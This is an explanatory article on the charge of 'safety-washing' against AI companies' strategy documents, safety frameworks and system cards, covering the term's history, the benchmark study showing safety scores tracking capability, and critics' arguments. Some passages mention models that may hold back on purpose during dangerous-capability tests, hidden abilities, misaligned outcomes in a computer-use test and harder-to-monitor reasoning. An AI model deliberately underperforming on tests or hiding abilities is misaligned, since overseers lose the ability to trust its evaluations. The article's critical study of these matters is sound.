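# Safety-washing as a charge against AI companies' safety publications

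## What does it mean to call a safety publication safety-washing?

Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that an AI company, product or practice is safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. The word comes from "greenwashing", the practice of passing a company off as kinder to the environment than it is. Critics mostly accuse frontier developers of safety-washing. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish a great deal about the dangers of their own products, including formal policies, test results and essays by their chief executives. A safety publication is any document in which a frontier developer tells the public how it handles the dangers of its models. Critics charge that some of these documents make the company look responsible but do little to reduce the danger.

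### The documents

A strategy document sets out how a company intends to reach very advanced AI safely. Anthropic (2026) publishes one on its website, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy, and alignment (making sure that models do not cause harm on their own). One goal was to build an automated method by January 2027 that finds ways around the company's misuse filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had met this goal on 6 October, by its own assessment. Anthropic says it publishes its goals because they act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together, and because it wants other developers, policymakers and customers to see where safety practice is heading. It warns that the goals may change, and it redacts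 the public copy, though employees and the board get the full text.

Strategy documents can be much looser than that. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a 30 November 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained a delay in training the next model and listed the laws he wants.

A safety framework is closer to a rulebook. The company names dangerous capability levels and states what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity,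 and AI that improves itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

Frameworks differ in content even though they share a name. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

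The third kind, the system card, is the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic states that it issues one with every release. OpenAI published results of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one internal test of computer use fell to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model, but Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. So a company may well publish unfavourable results. Anthropic now also publishes a longer document that covers its systems as a group. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues through numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is low, and lists among its limitations the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

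Company staff write all of these publications and usually run the tests too. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) found that much of the testing still takes place inside the firms that report it. Review is often internal too. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the reviewers are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the readers as regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, and civil society groups.

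AI companies' safety publications were voluntary at first. In 2023 several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in very general terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study that tried to score them, reproduces pledges such as "empowering trust and safety teams". METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic hoped such policies would become "voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Both happened, at least in part. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union back to the early frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier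 developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The existence of a framework is therefore weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than it was in 2023, when publishing one was a choice.

### The parts of the charge

Someone who calls a safety publication safety-washing alleges that the company made a public claim about safety, that an audience relied on it, and that the claim doesn't match the facts. They also allege that the company gained and that people there were in a state of mind somewhere between self-deception and lying.

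Even the claim can be hard to pin down. The first part of Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026 is headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". As a statement of fact, that would be a wild overclaim. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, reads it as an objective, and under the heading Anthropic admits to shortcomings in its own safeguards. A critic who quoted the heading alone would be attacking a claim that the company had not made. In other cases, the misleading claim is implied but never stated. Scholl's blog post *Safetywashing*, which proposed the word as a name for misleading self-portrayal, opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron features in its television advertising. The preserve is real, but it gives a misleading impression of the rest of Chevron's business.

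Whether people relied on a safety publication matters most to those who treat it as a promise. When Anthropic dropped several commitments from its framework in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises "that people relied upon". His complaint, which is also about lost trust, would stand even if Anthropic had intended to keep the promises when it made them.

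Other critics stress what the company gains. After the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme on algorithms and society, used the term "safety washing" and pointed to the legitimacy that world leaders had lent to the event. But gain is weak ground for an accusation, because almost any safety publication that people believe will help the company that wrote it. A company can also gain without anyone being deceptive. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026) argues that outside testing of AI models, a favourite project of people who fear human extinction, ended up helping the AI companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" even where commercial interests are prominent.

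Every definition in circulation includes a gap between appearance and reality, but the definitions disagree about the state of mind required. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes organisations that lead others to believe they are making substantial progress in reducing risk when they are not. *Safetywashing* (2024), a statistical study of safety tests that shares its title with Scholl's post, applies the term to presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Scholl thinks that the central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but he allows that some people who do it earnestly care. *Safety Washing* (2026) uses the term for the systematic overestimation of model safety by current tests, which requires no bad motive.

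A publication is most sensibly called safety-washing when there is a gap between its claims and the truth, and people with authority over it knew of the gap or avoided looking. The last definition, which treats safety-washing as only a measurement error, implies that a better test would fix the problem and that nobody has done anything wrong. Critics of company documents plainly mean that somebody has. Requiring a deliberate lie, on the other hand, would excuse a company that took care never to find out whether its claims were true.

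### Insincere or merely inadequate

People often also use the term "safety-washing" for a simpler complaint, that the company means what it writes but its plan will not work.

Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, gives the clearest example of a grave criticism of a company's safety work that doesn't accuse the company of insincerity. In a September 2026 post that Davis quotes, he wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks is inadequate. When the company rewrote its framework, he addressed the two complaints in separate posts, one about the broken promises and one assessing the new policy on its own merits.

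The distinction between an inadequate plan and an insincere one matters because the two charges require different evidence. An engineer can show that a plan is inadequate without knowing anything about the people who wrote it. To show that it is insincere, a critic has to compare what the company told the public with what it knew or believed. A company may also publish an inadequate plan without misleading anyone, if it is open about the plan's limits. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so a careful reader would not conclude that the defences are unbreakable. But a general admission like this does not correct a specific overstatement elsewhere, and a plan can be both insincere and inadequate.

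### Three invented cases

Suppose a company announces that its filters will stop anyone from using its model to design a weapon. Its engineers believe this and tested the filters as well as they knew how, but the tests were too easy, and outsiders get past the filters within a week of release. The claim was false, people relied on it, and the company profited, but it was a mistake rather than safety-washing because nobody knew it was false or avoided finding out. If a contractor had reported the weakness a month before release and managers had chosen not to open the report, the charge of safety-washing would fit the same announcement.

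The leaders of a second company think that talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction, but they publish a safety framework to calm a regulator. The head of security, who doesn't know their motive, uses the document to persuade the finance department to fund protection against theft of the model. The framework has done some good, through the mechanism that Anthropic calls a forcing function. Scholl thinks that greenwashing often brings real environmental benefit, but he still calls it greenwashing. By the same reasoning, the company is still safety-washing, because its leaders have misled the public about how much they care. But the charge is narrower if the company does everything that the framework promises. The document is then accurate about the company's conduct and misleading only about its leaders' concern for safety, and a regulator who cares about results may reasonably not object.

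The third company has a sincere safety team. The team writes that the company will not release a model above a certain danger level until safeguards are ready, and the leaders sign this with no intention of letting it delay a launch. Researchers who study organisations call such a gap between stated policy and practice decoupling. This is safety-washing, and the team is among those deceived. The team wrote honestly, but the company is making the claim, and the people who decide what the company does knew the claim was empty. Testimony to a safety team's good faith, however convincing, therefore cannot settle whether a publication is safety-washing. If the leaders had meant the promise when they signed it and abandoned it a year later, the original document would have been sincere. They would be openly breaking a promise if they announced the change, but if they left the old text on the website,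 the safety-washing would begin on the day they changed their minds.

### What would count as evidence

Outsiders can rarely observe the state of mind behind a publication, so they have to rely on signs such as vague wording. A sign is diagnostic evidence if it is more likely when a document is safety-washing than when it is sincere, or the reverse. Judging a sign therefore requires considering how often it appears in honest documents as well as how well it fits the accusation.

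As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 200 safety publications are safety-washing and the other 100 are sincere, so one picked at random has a 50% chance of being safety-washing. Suppose also that 90% of the safety-washing publications and 70% of the sincere ones use vague wording. Then 160 publications are vague, and 90 of those, or about 56%, are safety-washing. Finding vague wording raises the probability of safety-washing by only about six points, even though 90% of safety-washing publications in this example are vague.

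The 70% is the damaging figure, and something like it is plausible. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies they studied use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They gave the frameworks low scores overall but think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A sincere company also has reason to write loosely if it does not yet know what its next model will be able to do.

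Precise wording would be stronger evidence. In the same invented population, it appears in 10 of the safety-washing documents and 30 of the sincere ones, so a precise document has only a 25% chance of being safety-washing. A rare sign can be stronger still. If a leaked message in which an executive tells staff to ignore the framework turned up for 20 of the 100 safety-washing documents and 1 of the 100 sincere ones, finding it would raise the chance of safety-washing from 50% to about 95%. Not finding it would lower that chance only to about 45%, since most companies that are safety-washing would never leak such a message.

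Weak signs can add up if they are independent. Three separate signs, each as weak as vague wording, would raise a 50% prior to about 68%. If a single cautious lawyer caused all three, they count as one sign and raise it only to 56%. On the vague wording alone, someone who began at 20% ends at about 24%, and someone who began at 80% ends at about 84%, so two people can read the same document, reason correctly, and still disagree almost as much as before.

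A sign may also bear on only one part of the charge. If an outside tester breaks a filter that the company had described as robust, this shows that the claim did not match the facts, but not whether the company knew. An internal record of the same failure, dated before publication, would be strong evidence that it did.

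## Where did the word come from, and how has its meaning changed?

The term "safety-washing" comes from two older accusations, greenwashing and ethics-washing. A company is greenwashing when it gives a flattering but misleading picture of its environmental record. Critics who accused technology companies of ethics-washing were making a similar charge about the companies' ethics, and also suspected them of publishing principles to avoid laws.

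### Greenwashing and ethics-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, while he was a student. According to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from an American environmental group, he had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which would also save the hotel money. Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability* traces the word to the same essay. Such a notice may contain no false statements. Westerveld complained that hotels often made little or no other effort to cut waste, so guests formed a good opinion of the whole business from one minor, accurate claim.

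"Ethics-washing" entered debates about technology policy in 2018. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credited the term to a talk by Chris Marsden at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May of that year. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easy option, and that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. As one example, he described a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

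Wagner also proposed a way to tell serious ethical commitments from empty ones. Serious commitments should involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, and make clear how the company reaches its decisions. They should also rest on a stable list of standards, leave fundamental rights in place, and state what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. An outsider can check most of this without having to judge whether the company is sincere.

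The accusation soon drew criticism. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that technology companies were increasingly cultivating a shallow appearance of ethical behaviour, but warned against dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it.

Ethics-washing now means that ethics "becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", in the words of *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI. The study also lists "safety" among the words that companies favour over openly political language about justice. Some critics of ethics-washing, then, see talk of safety as a way for companies to look ethical. People who fear a catastrophe from AI have nearly the opposite worry, that companies will use talk of fairness to look safe.

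A related term, "AI washing", means overstating what a company does with AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) counts publishing an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as AI washing. It compares the practice to greenwashing because in both cases outsiders struggle to verify the company's claims.

### The first uses of "safety-washing"

The only evidence that people used "safety-washing" as early as 2018 is one person's memory. In a comment on Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, someone who worked in AI ethics in 2018 recalled hearing the term a lot and thinking it was well known. Scholl replied that he had searched the forum and Google before writing the post and had not seen much, though he might have missed it. The commenter then suggested that most of the conversations had taken place on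 Twitter and perhaps Slack.

This recollection is plausible, since "ethics-washing" was in use in the same circles in the same year and "safety-washing" is an easy variation on it. But it would also be easy to misremember one word as the other, and a web search can't find private Slack messages. The recollection is a reason not to call Scholl the inventor of the word, but it doesn't show what speakers in 2018 meant by it.

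Scholl published his post on 1 July 2022. He expected that as alignment research attracted more money and attention, more people would gain by making themselves or their projects look "more alignment-friendly than they are". He thought this had already begun, and he proposed the word because people notice a thing more easily once it has a name. His definition covers individual researchers as well as companies. Read strictly, it concerns only alignment, so it would exclude a company that exaggerated its protections against bioweapons.

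Scholl handled his examples with some care. He wrote that Chevron spends little on maintaining its butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. In a footnote, he added that this claim seems to come from *The Corporate Planet*, a book hostile to Chevron. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but he would not have been stunned to learn that the claim was misleading.

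He also guessed that hotel towel notices do the environment slightly more good than harm. He was suspicious because the concern seemed to depend on cost. Hotels might care less about water if utilities were cheaper, and Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulations cost it less. Similarly, an AI company might drop a safety measure if the pressure behind it disappeared. Outsiders can seldom find out whether it would, unless a change in the law or in a competitor removes that pressure.

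Scholl's one example from AI was a company that wanted to train a model to use every API, an interface through which one program gives instructions to another. He did not name the company, but the description fits the start-up Adept, which announced in April 2022 that it was training a model "to use every software tool and API that people use today". Adept's launch announcement called this the "most practical and safest path to general intelligence". Its reasons were that its models would be narrower than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own, and that people's use of the product would teach the company about their preferences.

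Scholl guessed that the project would make it harder to keep very advanced AI safe. He admitted that he hadn't spoken to anyone at the company, knew its plans only from its website, and might be missing something.

Scholl's example does not support a charge as strong as safety-washing. He had good reason to find the founders' argument thin, because a model that can operate every piece of software people use does not sound narrow. But he had no evidence that they disbelieved it, and people who sincerely believe in their products often make thin arguments for them. From what he knew, he could fairly say only that Adept's plan was inadequate.

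Readers broadened the word's meaning further in the comments. One, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, worried that safetywashing also misleads people who sincerely care into thinking they are contributing. Others disagreed about whether attaching a questionnaire on catastrophic risk to research papers would reduce the practice or encourage it.

### Vaintrob's definition

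Vaintrob (2023) noticed Scholl's post only after drafting her own, *Beware safety-washing*. The recollection from 2018 is somewhat easier to believe because the two writers arrived at the word separately, within months of each other.

Vaintrob's definition covers the safety of products and practices in general, not only alignment. It also covers giving the false impression that safety is a big priority for a company. So a company could describe all its safeguards accurately and still be safety-washing if it exaggerated how high a priority safety was.

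She lists four tactics. A company can concentrate on whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It can say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as a model that is not biased or hateful. It can set up a safety team and feature it in the media but give it little power. Or it can promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

Ridicule is an odd item on this list, since a company that mocks a concern is not pretending to share it. The powerless safety team is probably the easiest tactic to investigate, because former members can describe what happened when they raised concerns. One reader objected to the item about bias because they thought that preventing bias is safety work, and they feared that "safety-washing" would become a "bludgeon" in disagreements about the best approach.

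Vaintrob also describes four harms:

- People become confused about what matters, like those who want to help the climate and put their effort into reusing towels.
- People do harm by accident, for instance by working for a dangerous company or funding it because they believe it is careful.
- The public feels safer than it is, and so prepares less.
- Companies lose the incentive to improve, because they already get the credit.

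The damage to incentives could well be the worst of the four harms. If customers and governments cannot tell real safeguards from advertised ones, a company that pays for real ones earns no more trust than a rival that doesn't. None of the harms depends on the company's intentions, because a false belief about safety has the same effects on the people who hold it whether it came from a lie or an honest mistake. Someone who cares mainly about consequences therefore has less reason to ask about motives than someone who wants to assign blame.

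*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the variant "align-washing" to mean marketing alignment work to make a lab look safety-conscious and so avoid stricter safety mandates.

### A meaning from safety engineering

The opinion piece that AlgoSoc published after the Bletchley Park summit uses "safety washing" differently from Scholl and Vaintrob. It draws on safety engineering, the discipline that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants safe. In the piece, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argues that software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex that nobody can vouch for it, and that harm arises from the way a model interacts with people and other systems. Methods that only improve the model's output, such as training it on human feedback, seem to him to add a "safety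 veneer".

If Dobbe is right, a company could carry out its entire safety framework in good faith and still be safety-washing, because the whole approach is inadequate. The piece also accuses OpenAI of bad faith by comparing it with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest peanuts for salmonella until a result came back negative. The piece gives no example of OpenAI doing this with a safety test, and says only that nobody should be surprised if such companies did.

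### Capability gains presented as safety gains

The word acquired a technical meaning in 2024. *Safetywashing*, a study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If the score on a safety benchmark rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company could train a larger model and announce the higher score as progress on safety without having done any safety work.

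To find out which benchmarks have this problem, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test's results to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its results varied more.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

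Ren and colleagues then tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each set of safety scores and the capability scores, which compares only the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 100% if the orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. With five models, a safety test that ranked them in the same order as capability, except for two swapped neighbours, would have a correlation of 90%.

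For comparison, the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Some of their results were:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
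| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation matches human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
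| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is relevant to safety because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, which ETHICS tests, but no better at acting on them, which MACHIAVELLI tests. The WMDP result is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more in general will usually know more about pathogens.

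The study's clearest example of how a safety score can mislead is calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The difference arises because only part of the Brier score measures calibration. If C is the model's stated confidence and P is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score (lower is better) is the average of (P − C)², which measures calibration, plus the average of P(1 − P), which does not.

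Suppose two models are both perfectly calibrated. One is always 50% confident and is right half the time, so its Brier score is 0 + 0.25. The other is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0 + 0.09. Anyone who judged calibration by Brier score would conclude that the second model is much better calibrated, when it is only more accurate.

Ren and colleagues do not attribute all of this to dishonesty. Some research gets the safety label because a well-known safety team produced it, and some because its authors want a grant. But they also think companies report safety scores that track capability in order to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Their example is Google DeepMind, which used one version of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. That version had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and the test's creators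 had included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues call even this a mistake.

A improvement that correlates highly with capability can still be a real benefit, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever caused the change. Ren and colleagues object to the claim of safety progress, because the score would have risen anyway as capability grew, and the same growth makes the model more useful to someone building a weapon. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

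### What later studies found

The 2024 figures describe chat models that newer models have long since surpassed. More recent work studies agents, models that act by using tools and software. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe.

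R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on which score Wang and colleagues used. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have earned a headline score of 0.69 on the benchmark, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A company could therefore choose a flattering score from a respectable test without fabricating any results.

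Wang and colleagues also show how unstable such correlations are. Theirs was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and fell to 0.16 when they tested more. The 2024 study used 26 chat models, so its exact percentages deserve some caution too, especially those near the 40% line.

Other results from 2026 on how capability relates to safety are mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers and found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, although openly released models still acted on unchecked assumptions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that greater capability can also make a model less safe, since GPT-5 could produce a weapon design that GPT-2 could not.

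*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together. It reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability growth would predict. A company with such a result could fairly claim progress on safety. The 2024 study's advice to check each safety measure against capability before celebrating it therefore still looks sound. Its finding that "around half" fail the check applies to the benchmarks and models of its time.

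### The meanings now in circulation

People now use the word in at least four ways. Suppose that a system card reports a higher truthfulness score than the previous model's and concludes that the new model is safer. Whether this is safety-washing depends on the meaning:

- For Scholl and Vaintrob, it is if the card gives readers a false idea of how safe the model is or how much the company cares.
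- For Ren and colleagues, it is if the score rose only because the model became more capable, even if everyone at the company believed that this was progress on safety.
- For those who use the word for a fault in measurement, it is if the test makes the model look safer than it is.
- For Dobbe, it is in any case, because no frontier model can be safe.

Critics who accuse frontier developers of safety-washing in their strategy documents, safety frameworks and system cards mostly mean what Scholl and Vaintrob meant. Conduct that fits the other meanings can still be evidence for their charge. For example, since 2024 a frontier developer's safety staff could easily have learned that TruthfulQA scores largely follow capability. A company that knew this and still presented a higher score as a result of its safety work would be misleading people in Vaintrob's sense as well.

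## Who has made the charge, and against which documents?

Most of the critics belong to one of two groups, which disagree about what safety publications hide. One group fears that advanced AI could kill everyone and thinks the documents make an unsolved problem look managed. The other thinks the documents' focus on future catastrophes draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Few people in either group use the word "safety-washing", and many don't accuse the companies of bad faith.

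### Critics who fear a catastrophe

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes the most detailed case that companies hide unsolved problems. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though the views in the series are the authors' own. The paper examines five companies' safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from December 2023, the frameworks Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in February 2025 (xAI's was a draft), and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from March 2025.

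Collman and colleagues claim that the companies have not outlined an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that the mechanisms in the frameworks leave dangerous gaps, and that the companies "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems". Only the last claim could amount to a charge of safety-washing, because a plan can be inadequate without misleading anyone.

To support it, they reprint sentences from the frameworks and insert words they think the companies left out. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 Standard, the basic set of safeguards it then used, "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they insert "we believe". Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse", and they insert "we assess to". Meta wrote that its thresholds "prompt particular measures", and they add that this happens only if Meta's tests indicate that a model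 might have reached a threshold.

The insertions matter because a test for dangerous abilities shows the least that a model can do, and someone may get more out of it later. If a model guides a beginner through making a pathogen in a test, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back on purpose. Collman and colleagues complain that the companies treat the result as the most a model can do, and that none of the frameworks deals adequately with the chance that a test misses something.

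These insertions are fair corrections, but they are weak evidence of an attempt to mislead. Honest people often leave out "we believe", and anyone who reads a company's policy knows that the judgements in it are the company's.

Another example concerns AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic wrote that this ability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Elsewhere in the policy, it committed to making a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model (an account of how a model could lead to harm) that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues call persuasion an obvious counterexample. But the longer passage they quote begins "For each capability threshold", so Anthropic may have meant only that it would consider every serious route to the dangers already on its list, such as every way of using a model to build a bioweapon.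 Anthropic also acknowledged the gap about persuasion in the policy itself, and Collman and colleagues give it credit for that.

Their criticism of Google DeepMind's categories is more convincing. The company listed AI that can speed up AI research as a misuse risk, where the worry is that someone else will get hold of the model. Collman and colleagues think the main danger is that a leading company will use such a model as intended and produce something nobody can control. Filters and theft protection would not help with that. By listing the problem under misuse, Google DeepMind made it look like one for which it already had safeguards.

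They criticize the remaining three companies more briefly. OpenAI promised to run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", but nobody knows how often that is. Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could identify a causal pathway, but failing to find a pathway does not show that none exists. xAI wrote that its safeguards were adequate "only if" its model's scores on certain tests stayed within limits. They compare this to saying that you can drive to London only if you have a car, which is true even if there is an ocean in the way.

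Collman and colleagues want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including from dangers nobody has thought of. Even a rough guess would do, since 5% has very different implications from 0.2%. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They suspect that AI companies avoid such figures because honest ones would scare off investors and make policymakers ask whether the companies should exist.

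They don't claim to know why the frameworks have these faults, and suggest some mixture of "honest mistakes, habitual practices, motivated reasoning, cynical craft, or other causes". But they also write several times that the faults are no coincidence, and that companies are under pressure to avoid honest assessments in ways they can plausibly deny. Avoiding an assessment so as not to learn the answer would be safety-washing, whether or not the critic uses the word. They show that the companies have a motive to do this, but offer no record of a company deciding to do it.

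Some of the documents have since changed. OpenAI replaced its framework in the same month that Collman and colleagues published. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and on how the company selects their outside reviewers, which is closer to what Collman and colleagues asked for.

### Critics who point to present harms

In November 2023, AlgoSoc applied the term "safety washing" to the Bletchley Park summit rather than to any company's document. It complained that talk of existential risk "draws attention away from well-studied and documented harms" and violations of human rights. It noted that groups already suffering from AI systems had not been invited. It also argued that licensing the most advanced models would help companies keep their products secret.

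AlgoSoc alleged bad faith, writing that OpenAI "does not care an inch" about the harm it does. It cited the company's court battles over copyright, its treatment of the workers who label its data, its secrecy about energy use, and its quiet lobbying against the regulation that it asked for in public. If AlgoSoc is right about the lobbying, it would be relevant to safety-washing because OpenAI's private conduct would contradict its public statement about safety. The other examples suggest that OpenAI neglects some harms, but not that anything in its safety publications is misleading.

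A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) suspected AI companies of exaggerating both the abilities and the dangers of their products so that they could claim that "only they can protect us from the AI beast". The researcher thought misinformation was the biggest current threat.

The same objection returned in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published a series of warnings about their own technology. In June, Daily Sabah quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who argued that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* quoted Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She said that people were again discussing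 existential risk while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military AI that already kills people.

Drawing attention away from a harm is safety-washing only if it gives readers a false belief about the company. If a company warns about bioweapons and a newspaper then has less space for surveillance, readers may be badly informed, but they have not acquired such a belief. The warnings would be safety-washing if they made readers think the company was careful about safety in general when it was neglecting the harms it was already causing. They would then work like Chevron's butterfly preserve. A critic would need evidence that readers do generalise in this way, and Whittaker's and Shoker's quoted remarks do not provide it. Neither says that the companies' warnings are insincere.

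People who fear a catastrophe can also accuse the companies of creating a distraction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press for the same article that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" to act against AI risk. He shares Shoker's suspicion of the warnings but believes the future dangers are real and wants governments to do more about them.

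### OpenAI's strategy documents

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the company defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Both groups of critics complained about the post.

Critics who thought the whole subject was hype objected to its premise. VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender on OpenAI's mission to build AGI that "benefits all of humanity". She called the post "gross" because the company thought it was really developing AGI and was in a position to decide what would benefit everyone. The psychologist Gary Marcus agreed and saw "delusions of grandeur". Marcus's charge is nearly the opposite of deception, because a deluded company believes what it writes. The mathematician Noah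 Giansiracusa came closer to alleging deception when he called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" in Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI*.

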